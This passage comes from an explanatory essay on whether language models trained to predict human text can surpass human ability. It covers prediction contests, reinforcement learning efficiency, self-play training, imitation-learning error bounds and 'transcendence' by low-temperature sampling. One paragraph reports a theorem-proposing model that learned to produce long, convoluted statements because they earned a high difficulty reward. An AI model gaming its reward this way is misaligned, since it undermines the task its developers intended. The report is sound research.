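With that answer, the claim about the objective holds, but a model can also lower its loss in many other ways. Another commenter, Ward A, gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", where people care whether the model predicts "Kenya". The loss gives that prediction no more weight than predicting "capital" after "the". A model at human level in medicine could improve further by finding a pattern that doctors have missed, or by learning more surnames, more spelling habits and the house styles of more newspapers. Training favours whatever reduces the average loss most for the capacity it takes up. If records of a disease are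 a tiny part of the text, the model may learn the pattern doctors missed very late or not at all, even though learning it would lower the loss.

The replies also disputed Yudkowsky's statement that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. Kulveit argued that people also have an open-ended prediction task, because brains predict sensory input. For a friend of his who worked on the discovery of the Higgs boson, this input included data from enormous numbers of particle collisions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison with predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Neither task has an upper limit, so comparing their difficulty makes sense only if we specify how well each must be done.

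Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss on its own task was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task. He illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But winning a third of the games takes no skill, because a program can do that by choosing at random.

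Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering a narrower argument, that models trained to imitate human text have no use for abilities humans lack. He agreed that the broader comparison, as Kulveit understood it, is false. A later reviewer still criticized the post for advertising a bold claim while defending a modest one. The title is about what GPTs *are*, but the examples concern only their training task. I think the reviewer is right about the title. But the narrower claim, that these models do have a use for abilities humans lack, still holds, and it implies that the training objective does not cap them at human ability.

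### Whether the model thinks for itself or repeats human steps

Christiano expects a predictor to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he asks how a model does its most useful thinking before then. Suppose it has to predict how a news story will turn out. It can do this directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step, and use the conclusion they would reach. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing reasoning steps that people invented, and those steps work for the same reasons they work for people.

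In 2023 he thought that direct prediction and copying human steps each had advantages. Direct prediction uses knowledge about news stories that models have and people don't, while copying human steps seemed the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work. He expected AI to transform the world well before models could do without those steps, so experiments are needed to find out how much the steps matter.

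His distinction brings Yudkowsky's view closer to Silver and Sutton's. A model that relies on human reasoning steps could still work through them faster, combine methods from fields that no one person has studied, and make fewer careless mistakes. The online material for If Anyone Builds It gives this as one way for a student to surpass a teacher. But if the steps rest on a mistaken assumption, the model would repeat the mistake, as Silver and Sutton fear.

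### A contest between people and models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) directly compared people with language models that are now very old. It ran two next-token prediction contests on passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

In the first experiment, 60 people read a passage one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token before seeing the true one. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only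 tokens that were whole words, so some of it may come from the odd fragments into which models divide text.

Training rewards good probabilities for all possible tokens and not just a good first guess, so the second contest estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token. The 54 participants instead saw the true next token beside one that a small model had generated, without knowing which was which, and said how likely each was compared with the other. In principle such ratios are enough, because

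P(true token) = 1 / Σ [P(x) / P(true token)]

where the sum runs over every possible token x, including the true one. With a vocabulary of three tokens, one twice as likely as the true token and one half as likely, the sum is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the true token has a probability of about 0.29. For the full vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens, weighted by how readily the small model would have generated them.

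People again did worse than small models, including the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. This second result is less certain because the experiment used only 120 passages, participants could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. A person who expects the right words but misstates how confident they are gets a poor perplexity score.

The contest supports Yudkowsky on one point, since these models had passed human level at their training task and larger ones kept improving. But beating people at prediction can mean little for other abilities, since GPT-2 still wrote less coherently than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them and benefits from details that don't affect coherence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the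 models may have won because of their wider general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

### Why a better predictor would still write like a person

Suppose the model in the Brahe example could predict Mars better than any astronomer of 1601. Given the opening of a treatise from that time on why the planets move, it would continue with the explanation an author of the time would probably have given. Writing Kepler's ellipses there would be a prediction error, because no such treatise existed. As with the hospital records, the model's better knowledge would appear only in some contexts, in this case when it continued a table of observations.

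The pseudonymous writer Janus calls such a model a *simulator*, which has learned the rules of how text develops and can use them to continue text in the voices of many different characters. Yudkowsky rejects the term, but on either description a character can seem less capable than the model is. In a passage quoted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Janus writes that what a model can learn is limited by the structure behind all the examples together, not by the most capable example. Janus adds that getting this knowledge out of the model may not be easy.

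One way to extract it is to choose the preceding text carefully. A commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and would lose badly to Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the training games name the winner first, a user could write that White wins and have the model supply White's moves. Shlomi thought a good enough predictor could then play at a superhuman level. As with the factors of 10403, the order of the text changes what the model has to work out. titotal accepted that this might one day beat the best human, but still considered it pattern matching on human games, and much less efficient than a program built to win.

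Errors can also accumulate in long outputs. A commenter summarised an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a model can be good at predicting the next token of human text without being good at writing a long text. If a model describing a chess game writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't, it continues as though the statement were true, and the text drifts further from anything in its training data. Others answered that a model can notice a mistake and correct it, as human writers do. How often it does so depends on the model, and the ChatGPT games they discussed in 2023 don't show how often current systems do.

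Developers can change this with further training. The reviewer who preferred Nardo's post wrote that the question of what a pure predictor of human text could do was already "academic in 2024", because companies were adding RLHF, synthetic data and other training.

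## The case that human data is a starting point for learning from results

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel agrees with Sutton that language models don't learn while people use them, that the supply of human data is limited, and that even the tasks in RL are "human furnished playgrounds". He also thinks someone will probably find a method that starts from nothing and beats every system trained before it. But he doesn't think this makes imitation a dead end.

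Patel accepts Sutton's point that a model trained on text learns what a person would say, but he thinks it matters more whether this training helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards. He says it obviously does, because developers have used RL to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they couldn't have done so without starting from a model trained on human data.

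### Why rewards need a first success

RL makes successful attempts more probable, so with a pass-or-fail reward it has nothing to work with until an attempt succeeds. Suppose a problem has exactly one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that guesses at random produces the answer with probability

(1/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 1/10⁹⁴

A billion computers, each making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang, would have made fewer than 10³⁶ guesses. A model that has learned from human text is much more likely to produce a correct answer than random guessing is, because it gives each correct token a higher probability.

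| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the whole answer | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50,000 | 1 in 10⁹⁴ | 10⁹⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |
| 0.794 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8 |

A base model that succeeds 1% of the time gets a reward about every 100 attempts, which is often enough for training to begin.

Most real tasks are less strict, since many different texts can count as correct. Some tasks have no starting problem. In a two-player game, a beginner playing against a copy of itself still wins about half the time, which helps explain how AlphaZero could learn without human games. The arithmetic therefore shows that a learner needs some source of early success, but not that the source must be human data. For writing a proof or a long program, though, nobody has found a practical substitute for human text.

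### How little one result teaches

Even after the first success, a pass-or-fail result carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt, in bits, is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt marked only right or wrong gives the most information on average, one bit, when the model's chance of success p is 0.5. When p is 1%, a success gives 6.64 bits but happens about once in 100 attempts, and each failure gives only about 0.0145 bits because failure was already likely. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. A demonstration of the correct answer would give the full 6.64 bits, about as much as 80 attempts.

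Patel points out that each attempt may also be tens of thousands of tokens long. Spread over 10,000 tokens, 0.08 bits is 0.000008 bits per token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that next-token prediction can supply up to about 16 bits per token, or about 11 once the model knows how common each token is. A model that already predicts well gets much less from next-token prediction, but still far more than from RL.

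These figures make the success of RL rather puzzling. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post its author calls speculative, notes that RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates. It suggests that this is because the few bits from RL all concern whether the attempt succeeded, whereas most of the bits from prediction concern wording that hardly affects the result. As evidence, it reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, with a loss on every token, works less well than RL, though it should work much better if information per token were all that mattered.

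Even so, RL needs a strong starting model, according to the post. It describes RL's changes to a model as very precise but too small for a model to learn a language from rewards alone. Developers therefore add "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on text that resembles the tasks they will later reward.

A model may need new data for each new kind of task, which complicates the idea that human data is a starting point. Patel moved some way towards this view in June 2026, when he wrote in *The sample efficiency black hole* that it wasn't clear whether models had become much better at learning from a given amount of data. He thought recent progress had come more from training on broader and better data.

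### Imitation as reinforcement learning one token at a time

Patel also argues that imitation and RL are continuous with each other. An RL episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final reward. He describes imitation as RL with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the true one.

The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the model draws one token after "Seven times eight is" and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the true token. RL adjusts the parameters to raise p, while next-token prediction adjusts them to raise log p, and the two gradients (the directions in which the parameters move) are related by

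gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

For a single example, RL and prediction push the model in the same direction, but RL's average push is only p times as large, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. When p is 1/50,000, RL's push is 50,000 times weaker. This is the starting problem again, because RL can reward the correct token only when the model happens to sample it, whereas prediction trains on that token every time.

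Over many examples, the two methods can also lead to different models. If one writer in ten puts "fifty-four", prediction trains the model to give that answer a tenth of the time, but a model earns the most reward by always answering "fifty-six". Using log p as the reward would remove this difference, but then the model wouldn't need to sample a token, and the procedure would be next-token prediction.

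The comparison is even weaker for longer tasks. When a model writes a program during RL, a mistake in the third line changes what it has to do in the fourth, so it can learn to avoid the mistake or recover from it. In pretraining, as Sutton objected, the model's guess doesn't affect the text that follows, so it gets no practice dealing with the consequences. The target is also text that a person wrote, as Patel concedes. His main argument still holds, because imitation can supply the first successes even if it is a quite different kind of learning from RL.

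### Human data as fossil fuel

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He expected pretraining in its current form to end.

Patel defends pretraining by comparing human data to fossil fuels. An economy that ran on water wheels in 1800 couldn't have gone straight to solar panels and fusion plants, so it needed a cheap and plentiful fuel in between. Silver has used the same comparison to argue that human data will run out and that experience, like a renewable fuel, should replace it. The two forecasts are compatible, but there is a dispute over whether developers should still be building on human data.

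The Decoder points out that data, unlike oil, can be copied. A model doesn't use up a text by reading it, but it eventually runs out of things to learn from it. The comparison with oil also leaves open whether starting from human data does lasting harm. Patel notes that AlphaGo, which began with human games, still became superhuman, although AlphaZero, which used none, was better. He concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at large enough scale. One board game is weak evidence about language models, whose human data covers far more than how to play a game.

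### What people inherit from each other

Patel also draws a comparison with human culture. Nobody alive invented their own language or legal system, or most of the knowledge behind a phone. Thousands or even millions of people built up each field and passed it on, which he considers closer to imitation than to RL from scratch. He admits that people don't learn a culture by predicting tokens, and suggests that supervised learning (learning from given answers) may resemble cultural learning about as much as a plane resembles a bird.

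This is a reasonable reply to Sutton's claim that imitation plays only a small part in how infants learn, since an adult's abilities depend heavily on what other people already knew. But cultural knowledge also grows because people test what they inherit. A farmer whose parents taught her when to sow finds out at harvest whether they were right. Cultural learning is therefore evidence for imitating first and then learning from results, and it gives little reason to expect much from imitation alone.

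The order is different too. As Patel describes it, evolution produced an agent that pursues goals and can choose when to imitate, while developers first build a model that only imitates and then use RL to give it goals. He allows for the possibility that this "won't work." He also accepts that people learn far more from an experience than its final result, and that models trained with outcome rewards lack this ability. As one remedy, he suggests letting a model fine-tune itself on chosen material and rewarding it when this helps, though he is agnostic about how well it would work.

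### Who sets the tasks

If people write the problems and checks used in reinforcement learning, human knowledge still determines what a model learns. The model can still exceed human ability, however. For example, the proof checker for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, accepts any valid proof, even one that no mathematician could have found. But the choice of tasks also limits the model, because it gets no reward for skills that nobody thought to test or knew how to check.

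In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove people from the choice of tasks. One language model proposes programming problems and solves them, while Python supplies the answers. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the model may have to predict the output from the program and the input 4, find an input that gives 9, or write the program from a short description and several input-output pairs.

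The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.125 for one solved seven times. The reward is therefore highest for problems the solver can solve only occasionally, so the tasks stay difficult as the solver improves.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 and on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. But three of the four models trained on selected mathematics problems scored higher on the mathematics tests, with the best at 45.8.

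"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The base model had already learned from human text, and Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of task, wrote the prompts and supplied one trivial program to start from, though they say it wasn't necessary. In a test with another 7-billion-parameter model, they trained only the solver, not the proposer. The average score fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4, so most of the benefit didn't depend on learning to set better problems, and a model fresh from pretraining could already set useful ones.

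*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) retested two of these models on coding and competition mathematics. The self-play models did better than the base models with few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up with many attempts. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play can't find solutions to which the base model gives no probability. Language models normally give every text some probability, so in practice this limit applies to solutions that are too improbable to turn up, as in the 20-token example.

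### Where self-set tasks stop helping

Other systems train without an outside check on their answers. In R-Zero, one model generates questions and a second answers each of them many times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and found that accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and began to fall in round 9. To find out why, they trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. By round 3 there was no difference, so the rounds had stopped adding new material shortly before accuracy peaked. A majority vote can also reward a mistake that the model makes consistently.

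The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study in which collapse was the normal outcome if either the selection of training data or the link between reward and reality failed. Some developers provide that link with existing material. For example, SPICE draws its problems from collections of documents, and *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ties it to text people wrote.

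Checking proofs perfectly doesn't guarantee that the problems are useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a model setting theorems for a Lean prover learned to produce long, convoluted statements, because these earned a high reward for difficulty. Over 80 per cent eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or". The researchers then required each new theorem to help with a particular unsolved problem, and had a copy of the original model score it for relevance and clarity. They estimated that this raised the share of problems the prover would eventually solve by 7 per cent compared with RL alone.

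People contributed a lot to this improvement. The roughly 3,300 target problems came mostly from a collection of school and university mathematics, and the researchers wrote the scoring instructions after reading many generated theorems and noting their faults. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that a system of this general kind can increase its stock of proved theorems exponentially, even if it finds new ones by moving at random between related theorems. The proof assumes that the theorems are well connected and that training makes the prover good enough at theorems close to those it has seen. It counts theorems whether or not anyone would want them, and Bailey and colleagues had to supply that judgement themselves.

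## When copying demonstrations falls short of the demonstrator, and when it goes beyond

The three positions disagree about how much a model can gain from copying people. Programs trained to drive and play games by imitation often did worse than their demonstrators. Theorists have since worked out some of the conditions under which this happens, and others under which a program does better than the people it learned from.

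### How small errors build up

Suppose a program learns to steer a car in a racing game from recordings of a skilled driver. The driver rarely leaves the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. If the program drifts off course, it faces a situation its training barely covered and is more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such errors compound, and that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the length of the task.

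Let e be the copier's error rate per step in the situations the expert gets into, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost at most 1. Then

cost of the copier ≤ cost of the expert + e × T²

The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task gives the copier more chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that the loss does grow this fast on some tasks.

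Take a copier that errs once in a thousand steps, and count the steps that go wrong on average.

| Steps in the task | If it recovers at once | If it never recovers | The bound, e × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a model that copies demonstrations never recovers from a mistake, making a short task ten times as long makes the model lose almost ninety times as many steps. The growth slows in longer tasks, because the model can't lose more steps than the task has.

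Ross and colleagues also cite an example closer to writing text. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but when it runs it must use its own previous prediction. Their formula fits a task such as keeping track of whether a running count is odd or even, where one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. With one slip per thousand items, about 284 of the first 1,000 answers are wrong. Language models have the same gap between training and use, and LeCun's argument about long texts relies on it.

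Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The copier drives, the expert says what to do in each situation the copier reached, and the researchers add these answers to the training data and train a new copier. They then repeat the process. If the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the copier's extra error grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T. In their experiments with a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

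DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer new questions. A teacher model can fill that role, unlike the person who wrote an old web page. DeepSeek's on-policy distillation works much like DAgger, since the teacher responds to text that the student wrote.

### When a longer task doesn't make copying harder

For years, many researchers took the quadratic growth as a general weakness of learning from fixed recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often disappears if the copier trains with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

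shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and M is the number of different policies (ways of acting) that the copier can represent. For a tiny copier with 1,000 on-off settings, M is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If it learns from 100,000 demonstrations, then with 99 per cent probability it falls short of the demonstrator by at most 5.6 per cent of R. The number of steps in a run doesn't appear in the formula.

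This is consistent with the older bound, which keeps the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations and consider how likely the copier is to depart from the expert anywhere in a run. Until the first departure, the copier and the expert are in the same situations, so this probability is the same whether measured on the expert's runs or the copier's. A longer demonstration also has more steps at which the loss can penalise a copier that would depart. If the copier departs in 1 per cent of runs, it loses at most 1 per cent of R on average, even if everything after the departure goes wrong.

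When the reward is a single success or failure at the end, R stays the same however long the task is. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the number of steps, T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than its square. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert during training can improve on this in general.

Their result depends on several conditions:

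- The copier has to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns.
- The copier must be able to represent the expert exactly. If even the best copier errs at some rate per step, length can matter again, depending on how one measures the mismatch.
- The expert has to be predictable. If the expert sometimes acts at random and every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length in the worst case. If no single action changes the final total by much, the growth is only proportional.

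Human text probably doesn't meet the last two conditions, since people vary in what they write and no model represents them exactly. The theorem is still good evidence that generating text one token at a time doesn't automatically make errors compound.

The experiments support this, with one exception. Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to copy other networks that could make a stick figure walk or play the Atari game Beamrider, and the shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the run. The exception was a very simple language task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, where the shortfall did grow with length. They attribute this to the expert network, which must be more complex to handle longer strings. As a check, they used the size of the network's weights as a rough measure of its complexity and found that it also grew with length.

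Asking the expert can still help for a different reason. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very complicated and the second is simple. A copier with only recordings must learn the complicated step, but one that can ask the expert questions can get the first step wrong and learn how to correct it at the second.

These theorems bound how much worse a copier can do than the expert, however good or bad the expert is. They don't rule out the copier doing better.

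### Models that imitated ChatGPT

A model trained on demonstrations can also fall short because the demonstrator knew things that the demonstrations don't contain. In early 2023, many developers cheaply fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, and Vicuna's developers claimed 90 per cent of its quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this approach by training base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from conversations users had posted online: about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

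About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated around 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Results were much less favourable on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, the models did worse after training on the broad imitation data.

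| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| Plus broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Plus 6,000 ChatGPT examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81 per cent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used one 83 per cent of the time. GPT-4 rated 57 per cent of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98 per cent of the imitator's. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily miss that a confident, well-organised answer was wrong. In one example, the imitator's explanation of the difference between two learning algorithms followed ChatGPT's format but was entirely wrong.

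Compounding error can't explain much of this, since the answers to Natural Questions are only a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues attribute it to the amount of data. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the small models had, and the imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining text. They found that using a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. They also warn that training a model on answers it has no basis for knowing may teach it to guess.

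The 6,000 targeted examples closed much of the gap with ChatGPT, so imitation can pass on knowledge as well as style when it concentrates on one kind of task. ChatGPT may also have seen some of the test questions in training, which would make the gap look bigger than it was. Gudibande and colleagues used only simple fine-tuning, and note that the stronger model could also have scored the weaker one's attempts for reinforcement learning. The later conference abstract, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, is milder. It describes imitation as useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but still reports that more imitation data alone doesn't close the gap.

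Developers have since changed two of the conditions behind that finding. Gudibande and colleagues thought that broadly matching ChatGPT would take a dataset closer in size to those used for pretraining, and doubted that collecting one was feasible. The K2 Team's 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text are roughly 67,000 times their largest imitation set, although much of that text may be rewritten human material rather than answers from a stronger model. Someone who imitates a closed model also sees only its text, whereas a developer that owns both models, as DeepSeek does, can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry much more information per token. Neither development repeats the 2023 tests, so that study is better evidence about low-cost imitation of a much stronger model than about distillation as developers now practise it.

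### Why an average can't beat the best expert

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the model being imitated sets a rough upper bound on the imitator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a bound holds and when it fails. They define transcendence as the case in which a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts whose output it learned from:

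R(model) > the largest of R(expert 1), ..., R(expert k)

In their setting, k experts answer questions, and each question goes to an expert chosen at random, with the same chance for all of them. An expert may give different answers to the same question at different times. The model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, so it reaches the lowest possible loss. As with the writers who put "fifty-four", this means matching the true probabilities, which here are the average of the experts' probabilities:

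model(answer | question) = (1/k) × Σ expert i(answer | question)

At a sampling temperature of 1, the model gives answers with exactly these probabilities. Each answer has a fixed reward, so the model's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

R(model) = (1/k) × Σ R(expert i) ≤ the largest R(expert i)

If three doctors give the right diagnosis 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, a model that copies the group perfectly is right 70 per cent of the time. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so more data or a bigger model can't make the copy more accurate than the best doctor. This proof doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which is about how much skill it takes to predict the doctors, because the proof covers only the quality of answers drawn at random from the predictions.

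The proof also relies on every expert being equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60 per cent, and so does an equal mixture. But people write more about what they know. If each of them wrote 80 per cent of the text in their own field, a model that copies the text exactly is right in

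0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

of cases, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues mention that transcendence may be possible in this way, but leave the analysis to later work.

### Why a low temperature works like a vote

When the experts are equally skilled, a model can outperform them only by changing how it turns its probabilities into answers. Suppose a large group of chess players face a position with four possible moves. They choose the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly and samples at a temperature of 1 also chooses the best move 40 per cent of the time.

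The usual way to apply a temperature is to raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first step squares the probabilities, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.04 for each of the other three. After rescaling, the model plays the best move with probability 0.16/0.28, or about 57 per cent.

| Temperature | Best move, if errors are spread evenly | Best move, if half the players share one wrong move |
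|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 9.5% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 1.2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always plays the move with the highest probability, which is the one the players choose most often. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, although a move needs only the most votes to win, not more than half. The vote works because the players agree on the best move more often than on any particular mistake.

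In the last column, half the players always fall for the same tempting move and the rest play as before. The tempting move then has a probability of 60 per cent, the best move 20 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each. Lowering the temperature makes the model play worse, until it always chooses the tempting move. Silver and Sutton's examples of past ways of thinking show the same danger, since most people of a period shared the mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature leads to transcendence exactly when the most probable answers score higher on average than the best expert.

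They show that the vote also works for a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes answers at random. A player who plays randomly four times in five chooses the best of four moves 40 per cent of the time, like the group in the example, and a model trained on that player could learn to play the best move every time.

They also consider specialists who are always right in their own area and guess everywhere else. With ten specialists and four possible answers, the right answer to any question gets one certain vote and, on average, a quarter of the other nine, so its probability is 32.5 per cent. Each wrong answer has a probability of 22.5 per cent. The most probable answer is therefore always right, although each specialist is right only 32.5 per cent of the time on a test that covers all ten areas equally.

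### Chess models that beat their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested this with human games from the chess website Lichess. From about a billion available games, they selected those of players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500 and trained a separate model for each limit. The models were small, with 50 million parameters, and learned by next-token prediction on lists of moves and results. They were given no board, rules or ratings, and no scores for individual positions, unlike chess models trained on an engine's evaluations.

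The researchers measured the models' strength by having each one play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings they had estimated separately. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though neither was trained on any games by players that good. They played worse at higher temperatures, as the theory predicts.

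The improvement came from a few important positions. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent. In most positions the change made little difference, but in some it raised the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. These results fit the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

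The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too uniform. They write that a player rated 1000 may be like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000, because the weaker player lacks knowledge that averaging can't supply. To check the uniformity, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500.

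That measurement mostly covers openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. Another possible explanation is model size. Two models with different sources both stopped near 1500, which might be as well as a model this small can play from lists of moves. Training a larger model on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

If only one player has ever faced a position, the model has no other players' moves to include in a majority vote. Part of its success therefore depends on treating similar positions alike, a kind of generalisation that the proofs don't cover. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the model does this, since its internal activations group positions by who is winning.

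They also tried lower temperatures on questions about Wikipedia passages, using language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the answers improved. Lower temperatures therefore helped with language too, but the test didn't show transcendence, because it didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text.

Another possible way to go beyond the demonstrator is Decision Transformer, a system that learns from recorded attempts labelled with how well each one went. A user can then ask it for a better result than any in the records. This resembles Shlomi's suggestion of telling a chess model that White wins. The method requires outcomes in the training data, so the model is no longer learning only from what the demonstrators did.

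Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Their models only had to play at a rating of 1500, and millions of people play better than that.

### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can do better than each of the experts it learns from. In skill denoising, the experts' separate errors cancel out, as in the chess experiment. In skill selection, the model answers each question as the experts on that subject would. In skill generalization, it combines facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could.

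They tested all three with a knowledge graph, a large network of facts of the form "The {relation} of {one thing} is {another}". They took its structure from the database Wikidata and replaced the names with invented ones, so that a model couldn't know the facts from pretraining. Each simulated expert knew part of the graph, held false beliefs about other parts, and wrote paragraphs that a language model learned from.

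In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held an independent false belief in place of each of the others. When the experts knew 20 per cent of the facts, a GPT-2 model trained on data from 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, however, the model scored close to 20 per cent, as the proof for equal experts predicts.

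Real people often share their misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues turned to selection. They divided the graph into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different accuracy in different areas. A setting called α controlled how far the experts kept to what they knew:

probability of writing a fact = α × accuracy in that area + (1 − α)

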